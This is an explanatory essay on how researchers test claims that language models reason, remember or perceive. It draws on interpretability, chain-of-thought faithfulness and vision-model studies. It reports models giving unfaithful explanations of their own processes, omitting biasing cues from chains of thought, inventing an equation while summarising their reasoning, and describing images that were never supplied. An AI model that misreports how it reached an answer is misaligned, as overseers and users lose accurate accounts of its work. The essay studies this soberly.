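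GPT-2 Medium is also a weak reasoner. Kim and colleagues tested it on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions, and it reached 60 per cent accuracy on only four. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for those four. Some newer small models did much better. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights got every abstract argument right, along with 99 per cent of arguments with true premises and 90 per cent of arguments with false ones. It also suppressed the linking term, but at a different position in the sentence.

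If the content of an argument affects whether a system accepts it, that doesn't show that the system isn't reasoning, unless we say the same about people. Millière and Buckner review evidence that people are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism if they believe its conclusion, and that language models show similar effects. On Shea's view, we should expect these effects when learned associations operate alongside a general procedure. But they do count against the claim that the system applies the rule exactly, as Lawrence and Maasch require.

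### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a useful example because almost everyone knows one way to do it. To add 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, for an answer of 95.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model found this answer without writing any steps. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which replaces parts of the model with components that approximate them and are easier to interpret. The researchers then graph which components affect which others for a particular prompt. Because the graph describes an approximate copy of the model, they also need to confirm its results by intervening on the original.

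They found two main paths that ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which activated a component for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, which activated a component for sums ending in 5. Neither path was enough alone, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92, since the next closest, 85, is seven away.

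When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation is a good justification of the answer, since the method does give 95, but it conflicts with what the researchers found about the model's actual process. The explanation also came after the answer, so writing it cannot have helped to produce the answer. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn separately how to produce sums directly.

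Both methods work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5, so finding a component that does this would not tell them apart. They differ in whether they use the carried 1. Suppose an experimenter could replace the model's result for the last digits with the result from 32 + 51, where 2 + 1 gives 3 with nothing to carry. A model that used the school method would then add only 3 and 5 for the tens and answer 83, while a model that combined a last digit with an estimate near 92 would answer 93.

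### Heuristics and circles

Studies of how other models add seemed at first to conflict. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) described a "bag of heuristics", in which many units each recognise a simple numerical pattern and raise the scores of answers that fit it. For example, one unit in a late layer responded to results between 4 and 6 and promoted answers such as "5", "05" and "005". No single unit does the addition. The model gives the right answer because more of the active units promote it than any other number.

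*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reported a more orderly mechanism in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers on a generalised helix (a curve that goes round several circles as the numbers increase) and add them by the clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found this method of adding angles in a small network trained on modular addition, before Zhong and colleagues compared it with the pizza algorithm. The models could in principle add positions along a straight line, but preliminary results for one of them, GPT-J, suggested that this would be much less accurate, because its linear representation of numbers is noisy.

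Adding 36 and 59 on two circles shows why the circles are useful. On a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. The angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees could make the result look like anything from 93 to 97. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and corresponds to numbers ending in 5. Neighbours on this circle are 36 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees would not change the last digit. Together, the circles provide the approximate size of the sum and its exact last digit, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

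The heuristics and the circles may be two views of the same computation. A unit that responds to part of the large circle is active for a range of results, such as 90 to 99. A unit that responds to part of the small circle can detect results that end in 5. Someone who examines the units one at a time will find a collection of heuristics, but will find circles when examining the whole layer. McCracken and colleagues gave a similar description of the networks that add modulo 59.

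Two papers support this reconciliation. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites the heuristics and trigonometry studies together as evidence that general language models represent numbers on several circles at once. It also argues that a single label such as "addition" can suggest one self-contained mechanism where researchers find several that interact. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama adds 8 and 6 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of counting round a circle of twelve. The researchers isolated 28 units that write to circles of different periods, and found that the model reuses the same addition mechanism for all three kinds of question.

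*Arithmetic in the Wild* covers only one model, so this does not show that every model adds in the same way. It also does not show how closely the units work together. If the units are independent heuristics, damaging one should mainly affect the sums it promotes, whereas if many units contribute to each circle, damaging one should have a small effect on a wide range of sums.

Addition and the assignment task illustrate Beckmann and Queloz's argument in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that sophisticated mechanisms in language models exist alongside simple ones and do not replace them. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms handle a particular task, and how sophisticated those are, because a single verdict on the whole model would be misleading.

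### When a chain of thought is part of the process

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 before it explained the answer. Reasoning models write their steps before they answer, so the steps could at least affect the answer.

They may even be necessary for hard problems. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search in which each step depends on the result of the one before:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

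Here x is the problem, each s is an intermediate result, and the search stops when a result meets the goal. The number of steps depends on the problem, so it can't be fixed in advance. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces the next token. Wu and colleagues' model used about one layer per assignment, so its twelve layers could not follow a chain of forty assignments in the same way. If it could write down "z = q, q = b" and so on, it could continue for as long as necessary. In an idealised mathematical setting, a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can perform any computation that a general-purpose computer can perform in the same number of steps.

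A model that can use its written steps may not always do so. It may settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Testers can investigate this by changing or removing steps and letting the model continue. For example, if the model has written "7 × 4 is 28, and twice 28 is", a tester can change both 28s to 26.

| Change | If the answer depends on the written steps | If the steps only accompany the answer |
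|---|---|---|
| Replace 28 with 26 | The model answers 52 | It still answers 56 |
| Remove the steps and ask for the answer at once | It makes more mistakes | It gives the same answer as before |
| Replace the steps with meaningless text of the same length | It makes more mistakes | It gives the same answer as before |

An answer of 56 after the first change is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the error. Testers can reduce this ambiguity by altering a result that the model could not easily recompute, or by checking the rest of the output for any mention of a mistake. The change in the bottom row tests whether the model needs the content of the steps or only the extra computation from producing more tokens.

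Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2023. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, reworded the steps or replaced them with filler. The models' answers depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and very little in others. Filler did not produce the improvement that real steps did, so the benefit did not come only from extra computation. On most of the tasks, larger models depended on their written steps less than smaller ones did, perhaps because they could find the answers without them. These models are now old, but the variation between tasks is a good reason to test each use separately.

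A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. In another study from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern.

Even if an answer depends on the written text, it may not depend on what the text means to a human reader. Millière and Buckner discuss experiments in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little bearing on whether the final answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Such text may help the model in a way people cannot see by reading it. Nwadike and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a chain of thought for faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its answer) and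 validity (whether each step follows). Claude's account of its addition was valid but unfaithful. If a model followed a bad argument it wrote, the chain would be faithful but invalid.

Training can make a model's written steps useful without making them accurate reports. Developers often reward a reasoning model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. This encourages any text that helps the model reach correct answers, whether or not the text shows how the model reached them.

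### Correct answers and faulty reasoning

If training rewards correct answers, models may also judge reasoning by whether its answer is correct. Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) by asking models to grade solutions to mathematics problems. The most important solutions had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. To make them, the researchers removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, left out an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument.

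In one problem, Jeff has 60 cars and trucks in total, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution used pompous language and invented "principles" to argue that the answer must be 20 because 20 is the number that fits. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The summary of the model's reasoning included an equation, wrongly attributed to the solution, that was not there.

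All nine models in the study solved at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. They were good at grading solutions whose reasoning and answer were both right or both wrong. When the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty, grading accuracy fell to 25.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 51.6 per cent for GPT-5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 83.4 per cent. On an easier set of problems, 195 people solved 80.8 per cent and correctly graded 74.5 per cent of the solutions with faulty reasoning and correct answers. The gap between solving and grading was much smaller for them, though they did little better than chance when a step was missing.

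Sun and colleagues then examined four models whose weights are public. They trained a linear probe to tell valid from invalid reasoning, using cases that the model had graded correctly. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89 per cent accurate on new cases that the model had graded correctly, but worse than chance on faulty solutions that the model had accepted. As the model wrote its assessment of these faulty solutions, the probe's estimate of the probability that the model represented them as valid rose from about 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

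The probe may have detected which verdict the model would give rather than whether the solution was valid. The model's verdict was correct in every training case, so a probe that detected only the verdict would have done just as well. It would also fail on exactly the cases where the verdict was wrong. The researchers partly addressed this by training another probe on data that included the misjudged solutions. That probe still could not reliably separate them from valid ones, which suggests that the information was missing or was in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

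They also took faulty solutions that a model had accepted, made versions in which the final number was one too high, and copied the activations for the wrong number into the model's run on the original. This changed the verdict in 55.6 per cent of cases for GPT-oss-20B and 85.6 per cent for Qwen3-235B, the largest of the four models. So the correct answer helped cause the models to accept many of these solutions. The change in verdict alone doesn't show that the correct answer had made the models miss the faults, since any grader should reject a solution that ends with the wrong number. But in their written assessments, the models also overlooked or excused faults much less often and rejected faulty steps more often.

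This finding bears on Boghossian's condition, although grading someone else's argument is not the same as making an inference. The models' judgments of whether the premises supported the conclusion depended partly on whether the conclusion was correct. If the same happens when a model checks its own steps, "this follows" in its chain of thought may reflect confidence in the answer more than an examination of the argument.

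### What machine-checked proofs settle

In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, including some of Paul Erdős's well-known problems. A computer has checked many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is correct no matter what produced it.

These proofs settle the result claim by showing that AI systems can find valid arguments for conclusions that nobody had established. If "reasoning" means this ability, then these systems reason. The proofs also rule out some processes. A system cannot have recalled a complete proof that nobody had written, and it cannot have tried every possibility, because a proof with 50 steps and 100 options at each step is one of 10¹⁰⁰ sequences.

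Many other processes remain possible. A system might plan a proof from general principles, adapt pieces of known proofs, or make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Lean checks only the finished proof, which does not show which of these processes produced it. A mathematician's published proof likewise seldom records the failed attempts and lucky guesses behind it.

The evidence is less complete on the more demanding accounts. The assignment task shows that transformers can learn procedures that work for any content, but the detailed evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones that prove new theorems. The syllogism and addition studies found mechanisms that work well but differ from textbook rules. It remains unsettled whether a model takes its premises to support its conclusion, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it has beliefs.

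Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the checked proof, however the system found it. But a teacher who wants a model to mark students' work also needs to know how the model reaches its answers, because a model that solves every problem in the class may still give full marks to a circular argument.

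## Checking a claim that a model remembers or perceives

Claims about reasoning concern how a system gets from premises to a conclusion, while claims about remembering and perceiving also concern where its information came from. A man who accurately describes his fifth birthday party may remember it, or he may be repeating what his mother told him last week. Leading accounts of remembering and perceiving require a causal route, from a past event to the present recollection or from an object to the present experience. If these accounts are right, a correct answer alone does not establish that a system remembers or perceives, because the system could have produced the same answer by another route.

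### The causal theory of memory

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published an influential causal theory of memory in 1966. It concerns memory for events. Leaving out some technical details, Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, give three conditions. A person remembers an event if and only if:

- the person now represents the event;
- the person experienced the event when it took place;
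- there is a causal connection between the experience and the present representation.

Michaelian and Robins imagine Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he then makes up a story that matches the show in every detail, he meets the first two conditions but isn't remembering, because the match is a coincidence.

An experience can cause a later belief about an event without the person remembering the event. Suppose Roger described the show to his friend Lane before the accident, and Lane describes it back to him afterwards. Roger's experience is now among the causes of what he believes, but he has relearned about the show, not remembered it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required a memory trace, a lasting internal state that the experience produced, that represents the event, and that helps produce the recollection. Their account allows for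 reminders, so if Lane's story revives a trace that Roger still has, Roger remembers the show.

On this theory, a machine remembers an event if it took in the event at the time, kept a state with the event's content, and used that state to produce its answer. The machine may not need to believe that the event happened. Martin and Deutscher described a painter who paints a scene he thinks is imaginary but actually saw as a child, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a plausible case of memory without belief. But the machine must have taken in the event itself, so a language model that has only read a review of a magic show could at most remember the review.

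Neural networks pose a further problem because they don't store each experience separately. Training on one text slightly changes many weights, and training on other texts changes the same weights. Sarah Robins has argued that a causal theory that relies on such overlapping traces cannot single out the event that someone remembers. One reply is that a network can still produce a distinct pattern of activation at the moment of recall. That explains how the network can represent a single event, but it doesn't identify the experience that the representation came from.

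### The simulation theory

Kourken Michaelian once defended a version of the causal theory but later rejected the causal requirement. On his simulation theory, to remember an event is to imagine an event from one's actual past through a reliable process. In *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, Andonovski and Michaelian describe memory for events as a constructive simulation that a specialised brain system performs.

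Two kinds of evidence support the theory. People seem to use the same system to recall the past and to imagine the future, and a future event can't have left a trace. Recollections also routinely contain details that the original experience lacked. For example, people who have seen part of a scene often remember more of it than was in view. If a recollection can combine material from several experiences, sometimes none of it may come from the event being remembered. Michaelian sees no difference in kind between such a recollection and one that takes a little of its material from the event, provided the same process produces both.

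His theory sorts recollections by the reliability of the process and the accuracy of the result:

| | Accurate result | Inaccurate result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable process | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Unreliable process | Confabulation that happens to be true | Confabulation |

Under either theory, Roger does not remember the show when he makes up a matching story. The theories differ on whether a reliable system with no trace of an event can remember it. Suppose an assistant knows that a customer nearly always orders black coffee, and on that basis correctly reports that she had one last Tuesday. Under the causal theory, this is not remembering. Under the simulation theory, it could be, if the assistant has a reliable system for constructing past events. A checker who accepts the causal theory would trace the answer to its source, while one who accepts the simulation theory would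 test the assistant on many events, including some that never happened. The source still matters to the customer, because an assistant that relies on her usual order will be wrong when she orders something else.

Much of what people call a model's memory is memory for facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. People can remember a fact without remembering the experience of learning it. The process claim for facts is therefore weaker. It is that the system acquired the information earlier, kept it, and is using it now.

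### Weights, context and saved notes

A product built on a language model can keep information in three kinds of memory: parametric, contextual and external (Lin, 2026, *Six misconceptions about large language models*). Information from each reaches the answer by a different route.

- *Weights.* During training, texts that mention Poland's capital change the weights, which then stay fixed. When a user later asks for the capital, the question produces activations, and the weights turn these into a high probability for "Warsaw". The prompt does not need to contain the answer.
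- *Context.* A user mentions that her sister's cat is called Bartok, and ten minutes later asks for the cat's name. The program gives the model the whole conversation along with the question. Attention heads find the earlier mention and move the name to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer. If the conversation grows too long and the program drops the beginning, the name is lost.
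- *Saved notes.* A program outside the model writes "Her sister's cat is called Bartok" in a file. When the user asks about the cat in a new conversation three days later, the program searches the file, finds the note and inserts it into the prompt. The model then reads the name from its context.

Lin points out that confusing these stores leads to two opposite beliefs, that chatbots learn from every conversation and that they remember nothing. A tester can tell which store an answer came from by changing one and leaving the others alone. The table assumes the name is in only one store at a time.

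| Change | If the name is in the weights | If it is in the conversation | If it is in a saved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a new conversation with notes switched off | Still Bartok | No answer, or a guess | No answer, or a guess |
| Start a new conversation with notes switched on | Still Bartok | No answer, or a guess | Still Bartok |
| Put "Satie" in place of "Bartok" wherever the note has it | Still Bartok | Still Bartok | Satie |
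| Give the same conversation and notes to a different model | May be lost | Still Bartok | Still Bartok |

Deleting a memory store can give a misleading result if the answer is easy to guess or a copy exists elsewhere. To make guessing unlikely, a tester should use an arbitrary name as the answer. If the name appears in both the conversation and the notes, the tester can put a different name in each and see which one the model gives.

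Whether the note counts as a memory trace depends on which system the claim is about. For the language model alone, the note is like Lane's story, since the model kept nothing from the first conversation and got the name back from outside. For the whole product, the note is an internal state that the first conversation produced and that helps produce the later answer. So "the assistant remembers the cat's name" can pass the causal theory's test when "the language model remembers it" fails. The notes are part of what the company sells as the assistant, whereas a diary is separate from its owner, so one could accept this result and still hold that a person who looks something up in a diary isn't remembering it.

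A similar question arises within one conversation. Programs usually save some of the activations for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. These saved activations are internal states that last from the mention of the cat to the question about it. If the program discards them and the model processes the whole text again, the answer is the same apart from rounding, but no internal state has lasted. A strict causal theorist might count only the first case as remembering, although no user could tell the two apart.

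### Tracing a fact in the weights

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. For example, it should continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers ran each prompt normally and recorded the activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the tokens for the subject, "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a different recorded activation each time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

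Over about a thousand facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in the fifteenth of the model's 48 layers, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward units, which process each token separately, and not from the attention heads. The researchers concluded that feed-forward units in the middle layers store facts about a subject. They supported this by changing weights in one layer so that the model's output put the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

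A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where such edits work. They could often rewrite a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little effect. Once they accounted for which layer they edited, the tracing results explained at most about a further 3 per cent of the variation in success. An edit may work by adding a new association that overrides the old one without erasing it, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was stored in that layer. The tracing results still show that the restored states help produce the answer.

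Neither experiment connects a fact to a particular text in the training data, as the causal theory would require if someone claimed that a model remembered that text. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a suitable measure in 2021. They trained many models on random portions of the same data and, for each text *x*, calculated

memorisation of *x* = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without it

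A well-known proverb scores close to zero because models can learn it from many other texts. A high score means that the models' performance on a text depends on having been trained on it. This test is about as close as anyone can get to removing Roger's visit to the magic show and checking whether he still describes it, but it is too expensive to run routinely on the largest models.

### When the context contradicts the weights

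Researchers know more about how transformers copy from their context. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described one common mechanism in 2022. An attention head in an early layer marks each token with the token that came before it. When "Bartok" follows "called", for example, the head adds "comes after 'called'" to the representation of "Bartok". If "called" appears again, a head in a later layer attends to the token with that mark, "Bartok", and raises its probability of coming next. The Pythia models that copied rare and common words were doing this kind of task.

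A tester can check whether a model is relying on its context or its weights by giving it a prompt that contradicts what it learned in training. In 2023, Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-2 and Pythia models prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. An answer of "London" comes from the context and "Warsaw" from the weights. The answer depended strongly on how often the country and the false capital had appeared in the training data. The researchers also found individual attention heads that made one answer or the other more likely. By changing the strength of a single head, they could make a model give the answer from the context 88 per cent of the time on new examples.

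### Removing what the weights memorised

Merullo and colleagues went further in 2025 by removing parts of the weights. They started from the idea that some components of a model's weights are used for many inputs, while others are used for only a few memorised ones. To tell them apart, they estimated the curvature of the model's error, meaning how sharply the average error over many texts rises when the weights change in a given direction. Curvature is high in directions that many texts depend on and low in directions that matter only for one memorised passage, because changing the weights in those directions leaves the error on nearly all other texts the same.

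The researchers removed low-curvature components from OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The model could recite nearly all of a set of memorised passages before the edit, but only 3.4 per cent of them afterwards. Its scores on logical reasoning tasks stayed between 95 and 106 per cent of their previous values. Scores on arithmetic and on closed-book questions, which come without a source text, fell to between 66 and 86 per cent. Scores on open-book questions, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, barely changed. Recall of rare facts fell most. The model could still name the capitals of countries, but its score on the chief executives of companies dropped by 78 per cent.

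The contrast between open-book and closed-book questions is good evidence that recall from the weights and reading from the context depend on partly different components. The closed-book questions might just be harder, but that explanation is less plausible here than for H.M., whose brain damage spared some kinds of memory and not others, because performance on the reasoning tasks held up. It would still be a mistake to call the removed components the model's store of facts, because arithmetic needed them too. The model may look up some sums, as the first multiplying device does, or it may calculate them with components too specialised to serve many other inputs. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

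### Which claims about remembering pass

If remembering a fact means keeping information from training and using it without help from the prompt, then GPT-2 XL remembers that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The evidence from OLMo-2 supports the same kind of claim about many facts. For a commercial chatbot, a tester first has to rule out that the answer came from a web search or saved notes, for example by switching those features off.

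On the causal theory, the claim "The model remembers reading this article" needs much stronger evidence. The claim could pass if the model recites a passage that models can recite only when the article was in their training data. It fails if the model states a fact that thousands of documents repeat, since the model would know that fact without the article. The simulation theory doesn't make the claim easier to support, because nobody has shown that language models can reliably reconstruct episodes from their own training.

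The claim "The assistant remembers what I told it on Monday" passes under the causal theory if "the assistant" means the whole product and changing the saved note changes the answer. Under the simulation theory, the product would need a good record of describing past conversations accurately, with or without the note. It is debatable whether fetching a note and repeating it counts as constructing an event at all, as the theory requires.

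### Grice's causal theory of perception

The philosopher Paul Grice defended a causal theory of perception in 1961. In one of his examples, there is a clock on a shelf, and it looks to someone as if there is. Grice argued that the person may still not see the clock, because an expert could be producing the impression by stimulating the person's brain. If the impression stayed the same when someone took the clock away, we would be inclined to say the person had not seen it, because the clock played no part in producing the impression.

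Something can help cause a visual impression without being seen, as the sun and the person's own eyes do. A hidden torch may affect how only one object looks, but people see the object and not the torch. Grice proposed to identify the right kind of causal connection by examples, such as the way a hand in good light makes it look as if a hand is there. He left the details as a "blank space" for specialists to fill in. He thought that if we were unsure whether a creature with strange sense organs could see, we might ask a specialist to compare its organs with the human eye.

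Ordinary speakers may be less strict than Grice about what counts as seeing an object. When researchers asked people whether they would see the object in cases like his, the answers strongly supported at most the condition that nothing blocks the view, not a causal condition.

### Lewis's accidental and prosthetic vision

David Lewis thought Grice's question about the kind of process was the wrong one. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980), he imagined a blind man with electrodes in his brain that give him the experience of a certain landscape whenever they are on. A light meter on his head switches them on if the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing that sort of landscape. The scene causes a matching experience, but he doesn't see, because any other bright scene would have caused the same experience.

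Lewis contrasted this with a prosthetic eye, in which a television camera sends signals to a computer, and the computer stimulates the brain to produce matching experiences. The process is nothing like that of a natural eye, but Lewis was confident that its user would see. The difference is that the user's experience would have changed to match if the scene had been different. He required a large class of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that:

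- any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it;
- scenes in different subclasses would cause different experiences.

The requirement can be met to different degrees, depending on how large the class is, how many subclasses there are, and how close the match is. It also applies to each occasion separately. If a prosthetic eye has a loose wire, its user sees whenever the wire touches its contact, even if that is rare.

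In Lewis's hardest case, a man's eyes work normally and give him an experience that matches the scene, but if the scene had been any different, a censor would have stepped in and given him the same experience. Lewis denied that the man sees, even though the censor never does anything, because the man has no capacity to tell one scene from another.

Grice's account suggests checking whether a machine sees by comparing its process with human vision. Lewis's suggests changing what is in front of the machine and observing what happens, which is easier to do. But both accounts were about visual experience, and nobody knows whether any machine has that. Lewis left open whether something could see with a substitute that plays the role of visual experience. A tester who uses a model's answers or activations in place of experiences assumes that such a substitute is enough.

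### How an image reaches a language model

A vision-language model is a language model with an added input for images. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) describes the standard design. A vision encoder, a second neural network, turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. Another learned step, the projection, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. In the models studied in the paper, the resulting image tokens are placed before the user's question, and attention heads can use them as they use earlier words. Some other models, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, keep the image out of the token sequence and connect it to the language model through separate attention connections.

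Either design lets the image affect the answer, but a given answer may not depend on the image, because the model can also use the question and what it learned from text. If someone asks what colour the bananas in a photograph are, "yellow" is a good guess even for a model that ignores the photograph.

### Withholding the image

The simplest test is to remove the object, such as the clock in Grice's example, and see whether the model still reports perceiving it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers called this a mirage. When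 asked for diagnoses from nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases far more often than normal results.

They also gave four leading models six standard tests of image and video understanding with the pictures removed. For each model and test, they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (48 per cent) correctly without images and 76 per cent with them, so its mirage score was 0.63. The models' averages were between 0.7 and 0.8. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from that test, it outperformed the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

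These results show that many of the questions are poor tests of seeing, but they don't show that the models ignore images when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim this. A person who could guess that a clock is on the shelf may still see it when looking. To find out whether the images helped, the researchers discarded every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. GPT-5.1 had failed all of the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions without images but answered 67.1 per cent of them correctly with images, which is hard to explain unless it used the images.

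On a test about microscope images, however, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the 240 questions left after removing those that models could guess. Random guessing among five options would score 20 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the wording of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer. Still, the result gives no sign that the model got much from these images.

### Swapping and altering the image

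Withholding an image shows whether a model needs it, but swapping it for a different image is a better test of whether the model uses it. A model that diagnoses pneumonia both with and without an X-ray may have used the X-ray to reach the answer it would have given anyway. If it still diagnoses pneumonia when the tester substitutes a healthy patient's X-ray, its answer does not depend on the image in the way Lewis required.

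Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired each of 1,000 questions with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, these might be that X-ray, a black square, another patient's X-ray and an invoice. They tested ten open models, some in several versions. With the three unsuitable images, the original models gave an unsupported answer between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent of the time.

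The researchers trace this to the way developers train the models. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer a high probability, and the most that a model can lose on average by ignoring the image is

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains given what comes after the bar. If 90 per cent of the answers to a type of yes-or-no question are "yes", the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, compared with one bit if both answers are equally common. Even a perfect reading of the image can then improve the average by at most 0.47 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in them trains a model not to answer when it gets one.

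Ahmed and colleagues then trained the models in two stages, first to match questions with the right images and then to decline whenever the image was unsuitable. The rate of unsupported answers fell to between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent. It reached zero for blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind. The training also caused one model to decline between 3.5 and 25 per cent of questions that had the right image, depending on the training run.

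A model that ignored the image could not do this, because the question is the same in all four cases and only the image shows whether to answer. So the trained models meet Lewis's requirement to some degree. But rejecting an invoice only requires telling an invoice from an X-ray, which is not much more than the light meter could do. Rejecting another patient's X-ray requires finer discrimination, and the models did worst at it. Some of these cases are hard to judge, though. Two people who checked a sample of the replies disagreed on 46 of 140 that involved a wrong image of the same kind, but on only 13 of 140 that involved a blank image.

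A more precise test changes only the detail the question is about. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked leading models to count the stripes or legs. The models were right only about 17 per cent of the time, and mostly gave the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the background had made the usual answer more likely.

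These models plainly used the picture, because they had to recognise the logo to give its usual number of stripes. But if a model would have answered "three" whatever the number, it is like the man with the censor, and its correct answer on a normal logo is no evidence that it can count stripes. On Lewis's account, such a model may see which logo is pictured without seeing how many stripes it has.

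### Evidence from inside the model

Looking inside the models could show how they answer without using an image. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two mechanisms. A model may answer from patterns in text alone, or it may form an internal state like the one a real image would produce and answer from that. They call the second mechanism a "spurious image".

To look for signs of these mechanisms, Ben-Levi and colleagues asked two models questions in several wordings, with and without the image. They labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected that the image was missing. They then trained probes to tell the two kinds of response apart from activations recorded while the image was present. On radiology questions, an ordinary linear probe was right 72 to 75 per cent of the time. A probe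 that used the difference between two matched examples, one of each kind, was right 96 to 97 per cent of the time. The probes did less well on tests whose wording contained more clues, which they take as a hint that there are two mechanisms.

The labels are a weak point because a model that uses an X-ray to answer correctly is still labeled "mirage-like" if it would have guessed correctly without it. The researchers also did not test the effect of changing the activations, so they present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis.

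Researchers have better causal evidence about a state that both words and pictures activate. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched Claude 3 Sonnet for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable things or properties. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* recounts that one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it. Its strongest activations were all for the bridge, although similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly. The researchers had found their features using text alone, so the search did not favour features that also responded to pictures.

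They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude ordinarily said it had no physical form when asked about it. With the feature amplified, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. It also brought conversations on other subjects back to the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes and is not just a by-product of its input.

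This experiment meets part of the test for a representation, because changing the state changed the output in a way that fits the state's content. It is weaker evidence about seeing, because the researchers showed the model no picture and set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which no real input produces. To test whether the feature carries information from a photograph to an answer, one could show the model a photograph of the Brooklyn Bridge, set the feature to its value for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, and ask which bridge is in the picture. If the model named the wrong bridge, that would show that it uses the feature to get from picture to answer, at least for that question.

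Text and pictures activate the same feature, which also makes a claim about seeing harder to check. A question that mentions the bridge may activate the feature without any photograph, and the model could then describe orange towers it has only read about. Shared features may be one cause of spurious images, though nobody has tested this.

### Which claims about perceiving pass

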